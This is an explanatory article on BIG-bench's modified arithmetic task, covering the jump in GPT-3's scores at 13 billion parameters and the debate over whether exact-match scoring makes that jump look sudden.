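# Modified arithmetic in GPT-3: the BIG-bench task and the dispute over its sudden jump

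## The task: learning an altered operation from examples

Modified arithmetic is a test for language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. Each question shows five worked sums and leaves a sixth for the model to finish. In half of the questions the worked answers are correct, and in the other half each is 1 too high and the model's answer must be too. The test belongs to BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. It is known mostly for a plot in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), where it is the first of eight examples of abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. GPT-3, the model family that OpenAI introduced in 2020, scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply.

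### What the model receives

A language model processes text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single digits or groups of digits. It produces an answer one token at a time, and its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, so that researchers could compare the same design at different scales. Scale can also be measured in training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is about 2·10²² for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wei and colleagues point out that most model families use training compute roughly in proportion to their parameters, so a plot against either measure has much the same shape.

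The model gets its examples through few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts solved examples into the model's input without changing its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made the method popular, typically with 10 to 100 examples at a time. Its terminology leaves open whether a model learns a new task from these examples or only recognises a pattern that it met in training. Altered arithmetic is one way to investigate that question.

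### Six subtasks, and one item worked through

The fullest description of the design comes from MERA, a Russian-language benchmark that reuses the task. The task has six subtasks with 1,000 questions each. In the three control subtasks, the arrow symbol stands for the ordinary result, and in the three plus-one subtasks, it stands for that result plus 1. The examples in this table are made up to show the pattern.

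| Subtask | Range of each number | Control | Plus-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-digit addition | 0 to 999 | 466 + 214 -> 680 | 466 + 214 -> 681 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0 to 999 | 466 - 214 -> 252 | 466 - 214 -> 253 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0 to 99 | 46 * 21 -> 966 | 46 * 21 -> 967 |

The term "three-digit" is slightly inaccurate, because the generator picks numbers at random from the whole range and about one in ten is below 100.

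The task uses an arrow instead of an equals sign because an arrow has no settled meaning in arithmetic, so the examples can define it. With an equals sign, "466 + 214 = 681" is false, and it would be reasonable for a model not to continue a list of false equations.

Here is a plus-one addition item from MERA's version. A line of instruction comes first, explaining that the arrow represents one simple mathematical operation and asking the model to work out the operation and complete the last line. Then:

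```
102 + 435 -> 538
860 + 270 -> 1131
106 + 71 -> 178
700 + 20 -> 721
614 + 121 -> 736
466 + 214 ->
```

The ordinary sums of the first five lines are 537, 1130, 177, 720 and 735, and each printed answer is 1 higher. The ordinary sum of the last line is 680, so the right answer is 681. A model outputs 680 if it adds correctly but doesn't apply the rule, and 671 if it applies the rule but doesn't carry the 1 from 6 + 4.

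### Two skills, and what the controls can separate

Those two wrong answers come from different failures. The correct answer is x + k, where x is the ordinary result and k is 0 in a control subtask and 1 in a plus-one subtask. The model has to calculate x for the last line and infer k from the five lines above.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, study a closely related task that they call off-by-one addition. They divide it in the same way, into standard addition followed by an unexpected step of adding 1. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", they expect a model to answer "3+3=" with 7 if it has learned the extra step, or with 6 if it sticks to ordinary arithmetic. They keep the equals sign, so the examples are plainly false and conflict with ordinary arithmetic more directly than those in the BIG-bench version. They also pair the altered task with standard addition,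 much as BIG-bench pairs each plus-one subtask with a control.

Suppose a model gets a share c of the control questions right and infers the added 1 in a share r of the plus-one questions. If the two skills are independent, its plus-one score should be near c × r. A model that scores 80% on the control and 40% on the plus-one subtask can add, and finds the rule about half the time. If its plus-one score were 0% instead, it would be able to add but never find the rule. If both scores are zero, we can't tell whether the model can find the rule, because it would fail the plus-one questions even if it did.

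In practice, this does not fully separate arithmetic from learning the rule. A model needs arithmetic to interpret the examples as well as to answer the question, since it has to calculate that 102 + 435 is 537 to detect that the printed 538 is one too high. Some examples, such as "700 + 20 -> 721", make the rule obvious with less calculation, but chance determines whether a question includes one. A poor plus-one score can therefore still result indirectly from poor arithmetic. The controls also test more than arithmetic, because they use the same unfamiliar arrow and a model still has to infer from the examples that the operation is ordinary addition.

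A single score for the whole task also hides the difference between a model's ordinary and altered arithmetic, which the subtasks are meant to measure. A model with perfect arithmetic that never added the 1 would score 100% on three subtasks and 0% on the other three, for an average of 50%. Wei and colleagues describe the benchmark in their text only as a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, without mentioning the altered half, so a reader of their plot could easily mistake it for a test of ordinary arithmetic.

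### Why alter the sums at all

One weakness of ordinary sums as a test of reasoning is that the answers may be in the training data. GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, and its largest version got 80.2% of three-digit additions exactly right with few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues checked whether memorization could explain scores like this. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. The model's wrong answers also included mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which look like errors in calculation rather than in recalling a memorized table.

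That is decent evidence against memorisation for three-digit addition and subtraction, though the search covered only those spellings of each problem. It did not cover two-digit multiplication, where memorisation is more plausible because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, compared with a million from 0 to 999. A web-scale training set could well contain most of those 10,000 products.

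Altering the operation avoids much of this problem. Text in which 466 and 214 make 681 is rare, and Ye and colleagues likewise judge the task in their off-by-one experiments to be absent or very scarce in training data. The alteration rules out memory of the final answer, though a model could still recall the sum, 680, and then add 1. Even that model would have learned to add 1 from the examples it was given, which ordinary arithmetic cannot test.

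In a 2020 online discussion, soon after GPT-3 appeared, one participant proposed comparing its scores on real arithmetic with its scores on various invented systems. The participant argued that if GPT-3 could reason about formal systems in general, it should do almost as well on the invented ones, and its scores should depend more on how simple each system was than on how closely it resembled real arithmetic. Another participant suggested using an unfamiliar symbol such as "@" to make clear in the prompt that the operation was made up. Modified arithmetic allows a comparison between real and invented arithmetic, and its arrow serves the same purpose as the "@". The task can't show whether simplicity or resemblance matters more, because adding 1 to a sum is about the simplest possible change and also keeps the operation about as close to real arithmetic as a change can.

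The task's protection against memorization weakens over time, because BIG-bench's questions and answers are public and later models may have been trained on them. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) adapted the task in *MERA*. They released the 6,000 BIG-bench questions as a public set and generated another 6,000 for a closed test, whose answers they keep private.

### Five examples or two?

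The published plot is labeled "2-shot", which ordinarily means the prompt contains two solved examples, but every question contains five. The 2 is most likely a count of something else.

Fenogenova and colleagues call their setting for the task zero-shot because the examples are already part of each question, so they don't count the five sums as shots. BIG-bench's own records fit this reading. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 of these records and treated the number of in-context examples (0, 1, 2, 3 or 5) as an experimental setting, separate from the task. A user's post on the Hugging Face website, *few-shot setting*, is also consistent with it, although the post is about a different task. It cites the BIG-bench repository for the format of a few-shot prompt, which is a prefix followed by several complete question-and-answer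 pairs.

If modified arithmetic follows that format, a 2-shot prompt contains two complete items, each with five examples and an answered sixth line, followed by the actual question with its own five examples. The prompt would then give GPT-3 17 completed sums before the blank, far more evidence for the added 1 than the term "2-shot" suggests. This is an inference, because none of these sources gives the prompt used for the plot.

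### Scoring, and how people do

BIG-bench scores the task by exact match, giving 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. For the item above, 680 scores zero, just as 17 or a blank would. For a random baseline, Fenogenova and colleagues pick an integer between minus one million and one million, which has about a one in two million chance of being correct on each question. Random performance on this task is therefore effectively zero, compared with 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test.

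The other measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text. Lower is better. If a small model gives "681" a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). If a larger one gives it 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6. But if the larger model still gives "680" a higher probability, exact match scores both models zero. Much of the later dispute over GPT-3's jump is about this difference between the two measures.

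People find the task easy. MERA reports a human score of 0.999 out of 1 on 1,800 questions, 300 from each subtask. The questions came from MERA's closed test, not from the BIG-bench questions that GPT-3 answered, though the rule is the same.

The score also measures a panel rather than a typical individual. Paid crowdsourcing workers first had to pass a training stage and an examination. Five of them then answered each question, and the organisers took the majority answer after dropping workers with less than 50% accuracy on hidden control questions. On average, 95% of the answers to a question agreed with the most common one, so a single worker was probably right closer to 95% of the time, which is still very high. Hardly any workers failed to infer an operation this simple, although one participant in the 2020 discussion had expected a significant number of people to fail at inferring a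 novel operation from a few examples.

### What "emergent" means

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, which plots performance against model size or training compute, performance stays near random up to a threshold, then rises to well above random. They do not treat the threshold as fixed, and note that better training data, for instance, might give smaller models the ability.

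The definition describes a pattern in scores without explaining its cause. It also depends on what counts as having an ability. A model that always answers 680 does half of what modified arithmetic requires, but it scores zero under exact match on the plus-one subtasks.

How predictable the jump is depends on what the forecaster knows. Ye and colleagues trained a predictor on some of their BIG-bench records and tested it on held-out ones. Modified arithmetic was among the most predictable tasks in the suite, although BIG-bench had marked it as one with sharp breakthroughs. They hypothesize that the predictor could infer the jump from similar records, for other models or other numbers of shots. They think forecasting it from the text of the task alone would still be hard.

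## Published scores as models grow

Wei and colleagues plot scores for two model families, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. GPT-3's scores stay close to zero for six smaller models and rise at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA's first rise at about 68 billion. Wei and colleagues give a curve and a short description but no table of scores, so the results are better evidence of where the rise begins than of how high it goes. Their list of models gives exact sizes and training compute, and puts the 68-billion LaMDA model at 69 billion.

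| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | near zero |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | above zero |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | higher |
| LaMDA | 29 billion | 132 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | near zero |
| LaMDA | 69 billion | 292 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | above zero |

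In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later sorted 67 BIG-bench tasks by the model at which they emerge. Only modified arithmetic and a task on Hindu mythology emerge at the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Another 15 emerge at 175 billion, so only the largest GPT-3 model beats chance on them. Modified arithmetic is one of the better-supported cases because two GPT-3 models beat chance on it.

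The label "emergent" doesn't imply that the 13-billion-parameter model is good at the task, because random guessing gets almost nothing right and even a very low score counts as above random. If GPT-3 answered all 6,000 questions and got 60 right, it would score 1%, with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. That score would be far too high to be luck. Two members of Wei's team classified the BIG-bench tasks by hand, and the team acknowledges that the result depends on what counts as near-random.

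### How sudden is the rise?

How sudden the jump looks depends partly on which models OpenAI happened to train. Up to 13 billion parameters, each GPT-3 model used between 1.7 and 2.8 times the training compute of the next smaller one. The 175-billion model used 13.6 times the compute of the 13-billion one, with no model in between. A 50-billion-parameter GPT-3 might have scored almost as low as the 13-billion one or almost as high as the 175-billion one, and the line joining those two points on the plot doesn't show which.

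The plot also has a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. Steady growth can look abrupt on such an axis. Suppose GPT-3's score rose in proportion to compute and reached 30% at 175 billion parameters. It would then be 2.2% at 13 billion, 1.1% at 6.7 billion and 0.2% at 1.3 billion. On the logarithmic axis, these scores would form a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. On a linear axis, the six smallest models would all fall within the first 4% of the width, and the flat stretch would nearly disappear.

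A logarithmic axis is still a sensible choice for models whose compute differs by a factor of 1,400. A forecaster who had seen only the six smaller models would have had little basis for a prediction on any axis. But while the plot shows where GPT-3's rise starts to within a factor of two in model size, it shows much less precisely how steep the rise is after that.

### The same compute with a different result

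LaMDA's scores show that compute alone doesn't set the threshold. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA used almost exactly as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, yet it scored near zero. One difference is that LaMDA trained on less than half as much text.

The next LaMDA model, the first whose score rises, has 2.4 times as many parameters and was trained on 2.2 times as many tokens. Either change, or both, could explain the improvement. The GPT-3 models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens.

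Other differences between the families may matter too. The 62-billion-parameter model of PaLM, another Google family, beats chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and PaLM's splitting of numbers into digits may explain this. For arithmetic, the digit splitting is an obvious candidate. The model size required has also fallen since. In a demonstration by Ye and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 completes "2+2=" with 5 after seeing "1+1=3".

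### What the plotted score averages

Half of the task is ordinary arithmetic written with an arrow, so it matters whether the curve includes that half, and it very probably does. BIG-bench records a result for each subtask and a combined result for the whole task. In 2023, Ye and colleagues studied these records after removing the combined entries, which left 313 separate subtasks, including the control subtask for three-digit addition. A single curve labeled with the task's name is therefore most likely the combined score, averaged over three control and three plus-one subtasks, though Wei and colleagues don't specify this. Neither paper prints GPT-3's subtask scores as numbers, so readers can only estimate indirectly how often it added the 1.

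With few-shot prompting, Brown and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model scored 80.2% on ordinary three-digit addition, 94.2% on three-digit subtraction and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication, an average of 67.9%. A model that matched this average on the three control subtasks but never added the 1 on the modified ones would get half of the questions wrong for that reason alone and score about 34% overall. Any plotted score up to roughly that level could therefore come from a model that never applied the altered rule.

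The same score could also come from a model that always followed it. If arithmetic and inferring the rule are independent skills, the overall score is the average of the control score c and the plus-one score c × r, which is c(1 + r)/2. Very different models can then end up in the same place:

| Control score (c) | How often the model infers the added 1 (r) | Plus-one score | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
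| 68% | never | 0% | 34% |
| 45% | half the time | 22.5% | 34% |
| 34% | always | 34% | 34% |

Only an overall score above 50% would prove that a model sometimes added the 1.

The 34% is only a rough limit. Brown and colleagues wrote their questions in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", so the model didn't have to infer the operation. They also typically used more examples than the five in a BIG-bench item. With a single example, the same model scored 65.5%, 78.7% and 27.4% on the three operations, which would lower the control-only figure to about 29%. GPT-3 may have done better or worse than this on questions written with arrows.

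### A jump in ordinary arithmetic

GPT-3's ordinary arithmetic improved sharply over the same range of sizes. Brown and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and scored below 10% on every other operation they tested. The 175-billion-parameter model averaged 67.9% on the three of those other operations that modified arithmetic uses. Even without examples, the largest model did significantly better than any smaller model did with examples.

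If both models had these skills but never added the 1, their overall scores on modified arithmetic would be below 5% and about 34%, respectively. The score would climb steeply from a low start even though neither model had learned the altered rule. Wei and colleagues also report that ordinary three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the same model at which modified arithmetic emerges.

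Both halves of the task may well have improved together, since the plus-one half also needs ordinary arithmetic. That possibility makes the combined curve weak evidence that GPT-3 suddenly learned to follow a new rule.

Results on other invented tasks give some reason to think that GPT-3 could have inferred the added 1. Brown and colleagues inserted random symbols between the letters of words, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. The largest model solved about 8% of these puzzles with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100, so the examples clearly helped. Scores on their word puzzles mostly improved smoothly with model size, although no model could reverse the letters of a word. But deleting symbols is a different skill from adding 1, and BIG-bench provides far fewer than 100 examples.

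The difficulty of the sums probably also affects where the rise begins. Wei and colleagues classify BIG-bench's general arithmetic task as emerging at only 1 billion parameters, and several tasks called "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly with size. If modified arithmetic had used one-digit sums, GPT-3's scores might have risen at a smaller model size or more gradually, even with the same rule to learn.

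### Predicting the jump from other results

Ye and colleagues found modified arithmetic predictable in their 2023 study, mostly because of the data their predictor had already been given. Without that explanation, the finding would seem hard to reconcile with a sudden jump.

The predictor is a small neural network that takes a model's family and size, the subtask and the number of shots, and predicts a score between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues split their records at random into ten parts and tested the predictor on parts they had held back. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, was 0.95 overall. At least one subtask of modified arithmetic was among the five most predictable.

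With a random split, the predictor may be trained on a model's 1-shot and 3-shot scores on a subtask, then tested on the same model's 2-shot score. This is interpolation, and a jump in the 2-shot score is easy to predict when the 1-shot and 3-shot scores show the same jump.

For the same prediction error, R² also tends to be higher on tasks with jumps. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true scores, and that variance is large when some models score near zero and others score high. A typical error of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.94 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, but an R² of zero if their standard deviation is 0.05. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that differences in variance complicate comparisons between groups of results.

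Forecasting larger models went much worse. The table shows what happened when they held out all results of one kind, across all subtasks:

| Results held out | R² |
| --- | --- |
| All 3-shot results | 0.93 |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 |
| Largest PaLM model | 0.15 |

The GPT-3 test is the most relevant, because it required a forecast across the same 13.6-fold gap in compute. But the predictor had data from large models in other families on the same subtasks, and no such data exists when forecasting the first model of a new size. The test's R² is also an average over many kinds of task, so the predictor's accuracy on modified arithmetic alone could be quite different. In another test, Ye and colleagues withheld all of a model family's results on a subtask, and the errors they examined included several predicted jumps that didn't happen.

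### Training loss instead of size

The gap between GPT-3's two largest models leaves open whether closer measurements would still show a sharp turn. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. That gives roughly 60 to 70 measurements per model, compared with one per model in the GPT-3 plot.

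They plotted scores against pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text, which falls as a model learns. They reported a clear tipping point in the curves for three BIG-bench tasks.

Modified arithmetic is probably one of these three tasks, but the researchers don't name them. They write only that they started with four tasks from Wei and colleagues and dropped figure-of-speech detection because its test set was too small. But figure-of-speech detection isn't among the four BIG-bench tasks in the published plot, which are modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration, word unscrambling and Persian question answering.

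Du and colleagues use the tipping point to explain why abilities appear at particular model sizes. They assume that the score stays at chance until the loss L falls below a threshold η (eta). For a fixed amount of training text, they take the loss to fall smoothly with the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

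N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smooth improvement in loss can thus produce a threshold in model size, but the derivation starts from a threshold in loss and doesn't explain why there should be one.

On the 12 datasets in their main experiments, models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. Training a small model for longer could therefore make up for its size. This fits the finding that GPT-3 and LaMDA got different results with equal compute. It can't confirm that loss explains the difference, though, because losses on different training texts aren't directly comparable.

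A steep climb in scores plotted against loss can also stretch over hundreds of billions of training tokens, because loss usually falls slowly late in training. Du and colleagues still found tipping points with continuous measures, but they tried those measures only on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, where the model picks an option instead of writing out a number.

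## Whether exact-match scoring creates the jump

A score can jump even though the model improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many reported emergent abilities. Exact match gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a model can improve a lot before its score moves. They also gave two lesser causes, which were too few test questions to tell a low score from zero and too few large models to show the shape of the rise. Their main example was GPT-3's arithmetic, but they tested ordinary arithmetic, not the modified kind.

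### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts with the cross-entropy loss per token. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N₀/N)^α

Here N₀ and α are positive constants. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the model's probability for the correct token:

p = exp(−(N₀/N)^α)

Suppose an answer has T tokens, and the model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. Exact match requires all of them:

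exact match ≈ p^T

The alternative is token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's answer into the correct one. Counting only substitutions, its expected value is:

edit distance ≈ T(1 − p)

If a model gets each token of a four-token answer right with probability p, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises exact match from 0.01% to 6%, which would look almost flat on a plot. Raising p by the same amount again, to 0.9, raises exact match to 66%. Edit distance falls by 1.6 both times, from 3.6 to 2 and then to 0.4.

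This distortion disappears when the answer is one token long. Exact match is then p and edit distance is 1 − p, which is the same curve upside down, so any jump in the score is a jump in the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

The next table gives the formulas' results for four of GPT-3's sizes. The constants are invented, with α set to 0.5 and N₀ chosen so that p is 50% at 13 billion parameters.

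| Parameters | Exact match, one token | Exact match, two tokens | Exact match, four tokens | Edit distance, four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 11% | 1.2% | 0.02% | 3.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 38% | 15% | 2% | 2.5 |
| 13 billion | 50% | 25% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 175 billion | 83% | 69% | 47% | 0.7 |

The four-token scores look much like the published curve for modified arithmetic, and the one-token scores don't.

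However, in this model longer answers delay the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. Raising p to the power T gives exp(−T(N₀/N)^α), which is the one-token formula with N₀ multiplied by T^(1/α). With α at 0.5, a language model needs 16 times as many parameters to reach the same score on four-token answers as on one-token answers. So one-token answers can also produce a long flat stretch and then a climb, if the task is hard enough that p starts near zero.

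Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas wrongly assume that token errors are independent and that every token has the same error rate. They use the formulas to get the general shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores.

### How many tokens GPT-3 needed

The argument is strongest for answers of many tokens, but GPT-3 used very few for the answers in this task. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) point out in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* that its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, doesn't split numbers into single digits. Every number up to 521 has its own token, as do many larger ones, so a three-digit answer takes one or two. Among four-digit numbers, 95.7% take two tokens and 2.0% take one, according to the blog post *bpe blues +*. The splits follow no obvious rule. For example, 2249 becomes 2 and 249, while 2250 becomes 22 and 50 (*Integer tokenization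 is now much less insane*, 2024).

No answer in modified arithmetic has more than four digits. About half of the addition answers and about two thirds of the multiplication answers have four. Addition answers take at most two tokens, because the largest possible one is 1999 and the first number that needs three tokens is 4761. The model also has to stop after the last digit, but the worked examples make that easy.

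T is therefore usually 1 or 2. With two tokens, exact match rises from 25% to 81% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a much smaller distortion than with four. A model that scores 1% would have a p of 32% if answers had four tokens, 10% if they had two, and 1% if they had one. GPT-3's smaller models scored near zero on this task, so they were probably bad at producing even individual tokens.

Errors could still compound inside the model. To output "681" as a single token, it has to get the hundreds, tens and units digits right at once. Even if it improves smoothly on each digit, its probability of producing the whole token can rise steeply. Token edit distance would then show the jump too, because the token is either right or wrong.

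Smooth improvement fits GPT-3's scores on ordinary three-digit addition well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes figures from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues: 1% for a model of about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the smallest is the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, fitting the power-law formula to the two smaller models gives an α of about 0.9 and predicts 79% for the largest. The number of tokens, T, doesn't affect this calculation, because changing T has the same effect as changing N₀.

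This is only a rough check. Rounding in the 1% figure alone could move the prediction to between about 71% and 87%, and many other smooth curves would pass near three points. Still, the check shows that a rise from 8% to 80% doesn't require a sudden change in how the model improves. But the improvement is fast, since an α of 0.9 means that the loss on these answers nearly halves each time the model doubles in size. Nobody can repeat the calculation for modified arithmetic from the published paper, because Wei and colleagues give no table of scores.

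### The experiments on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues ran two ordinary arithmetic tasks, multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers, each with two examples in the prompt. They used the four models of the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family that OpenAI offered through its programming interface in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. (InstructGPT models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.)

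Under exact match, scores jumped when the correct answer had four or five digits. The researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance and reported that performance improved smoothly with model size. As their formulas predict, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not test the plus-one rule or the 13-billion-parameter model, where GPT-3's score on modified arithmetic starts to rise. The largest model it tests is 26 times the size of the next largest. A line across such a wide gap can look smooth under any metric, so these results can't show what happens around 13 billion parameters.

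A second experiment used more test questions, and every model scored above chance even under exact match, so the small models had some ability to do the sums. This finding matters less for modified arithmetic, where even a very low score beats chance.

Berti and colleagues object that the plot of this second experiment has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes the curves look smoother. On longer answers, accuracy still climbs from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. They also find the edit-distance curves irregular for several answer lengths and note that Schaeffer and colleagues give no statistical test of how well their formulas fit.

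### The survey of BIG-bench metrics

If emergence depends on the metric, it should cluster under a few metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this across BIG-bench with an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next. A family whose scores barely improve and then jump gets a high emergence score. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent tasks, more than 92% of cases fell under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise.

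These figures fit the metric argument, but they are weaker evidence than they look. If most BIG-bench tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grade, most emergent tasks will too. Several of the 39 metrics measure things like gender bias, where a lack of emergent abilities tells us little. The figures also depend on the cutoff for emergence. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, and point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

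Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. They took multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps and rescored them by Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right one. The jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and say that one showed no jump under the original metric either. Modified arithmetic could not be among them, because the model has to write out a number instead of choosing an option.

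Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in small image-processing networks. In one experiment, the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created the jump in GPT-3's scores.

### Wei and colleagues' own checks

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation in 2022 and checked it on modified arithmetic using LaMDA. For models up to about 10²² training FLOPs, the error rate was close to 100%, but the cross-entropy loss still improved with scale. They also saw an "elbow" in the loss where the error rate began to drop.

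The first finding favours Schaeffer and colleagues, because it means that exact match hid real progress. But that progress may not have been in arithmetic. Suppose the answer has three digits and a model spreads its probability evenly over all 900 three-digit numbers. Its total loss on the answer is 6.8, and it gets 0.1% right. If it learns to get the first digit right, the loss falls to 4.6 and the score rises to 1%. The model has become better at estimating the size of the answer, but it may not have learned anything about the added 1.

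Under a single power law, each doubling in model size removes the same fraction of the loss, so the improvements get smaller and smaller. If the elbow in LaMDA's curve is a turn towards faster improvement, which is the natural reading, a single power law doesn't describe LaMDA on this task, though one with a break in it might. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss such "broken" power laws and accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

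LaMDA's elbow falls where the amount of training text also more than doubled, so longer training may account for part of it.

Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks, including modified arithmetic, with every metric that BIG-bench provides, some of which give partial credit. The jump appeared under every metric, and they concluded that exact-match scoring does not fully explain it.

This check is weak for modified arithmetic. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that an answer shares with the correct one. Each answer in this task is a single "word", so 680 gets no credit when the correct answer is 681. Wei and colleagues left word unscrambling out of the comparison for much the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue from simulations that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum scores fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly. The loss curve is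 therefore much better evidence than the jump under these metrics.

### Partial credit for missing the rule

Token edit distance is also flawed because it rewards answers for resembling the correct one, even when their values are far off. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 needs only one edit, although it is wrong by 7,000.

They don't apply this objection to modified arithmetic, but it is more serious there. A model that adds perfectly but never applies the plus-one rule would answer 680 instead of 681, getting two of the three tokens right if each digit is a token. Adding 1 to a number changes about 1.1 digits on average, so this model's answers to plus-one questions would average about 1.1 edits from the correct ones. If a larger model always applied the rule, exact match on the plus-one subtasks would rise from 0% to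 100%, but edit distance would fall only from 1.1 to 0, making learning the rule look like a minor correction.

With GPT-3's tokens, the credit is more arbitrary. Suppose the correct answer is 681 and the model writes 680. If each number is a single token, 680 gets no credit, just as under exact match. If 681 is two tokens and 680 is one, turning 680 into 681 takes two edits, so 680 scores as badly as a random guess.

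A better measure would be how much the plus-one examples shift a model's probability from 680 towards 681. If this shift grew gradually with model size across GPT-3's smaller models, that would be good evidence that exact match had hidden the early stages of learning the rule. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends, in general, replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible before claiming emergence.

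Wei has defended exact match on different grounds, arguing that for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise holds that the dispute is partly about what a metric shows about mastery of the task, not just the metric's mathematical form. This is a good reason to use exact match when deciding whether a model can do the task, but it doesn't justify ignoring other measures when predicting which model will be the first to succeed.

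### Where the dispute stands

Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than the word "mirage" in their title suggests. In an early version of the paper, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but in the final version they say only that it is possibly responsible for some of them. In both versions, they state that they are not claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities.

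Later reviews mostly take a middle position. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) accept that some abilities improve continuously under different metrics, but note that other studies question how general this is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. None of this work settles whether exact-match scoring creates GPT-3's jump on modified arithmetic.

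Random differences between training runs may affect any curve with a single model at each size. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models per size on tasks such as adding numbers written in reverse. Near the size where the ability appeared, some training runs succeeded and others failed, though they differed only in their random starting points. The chance of success rose smoothly with size. If GPT-3 behaved the same way, a second 13-billion-parameter model might have scored quite differently from the one on the plot.

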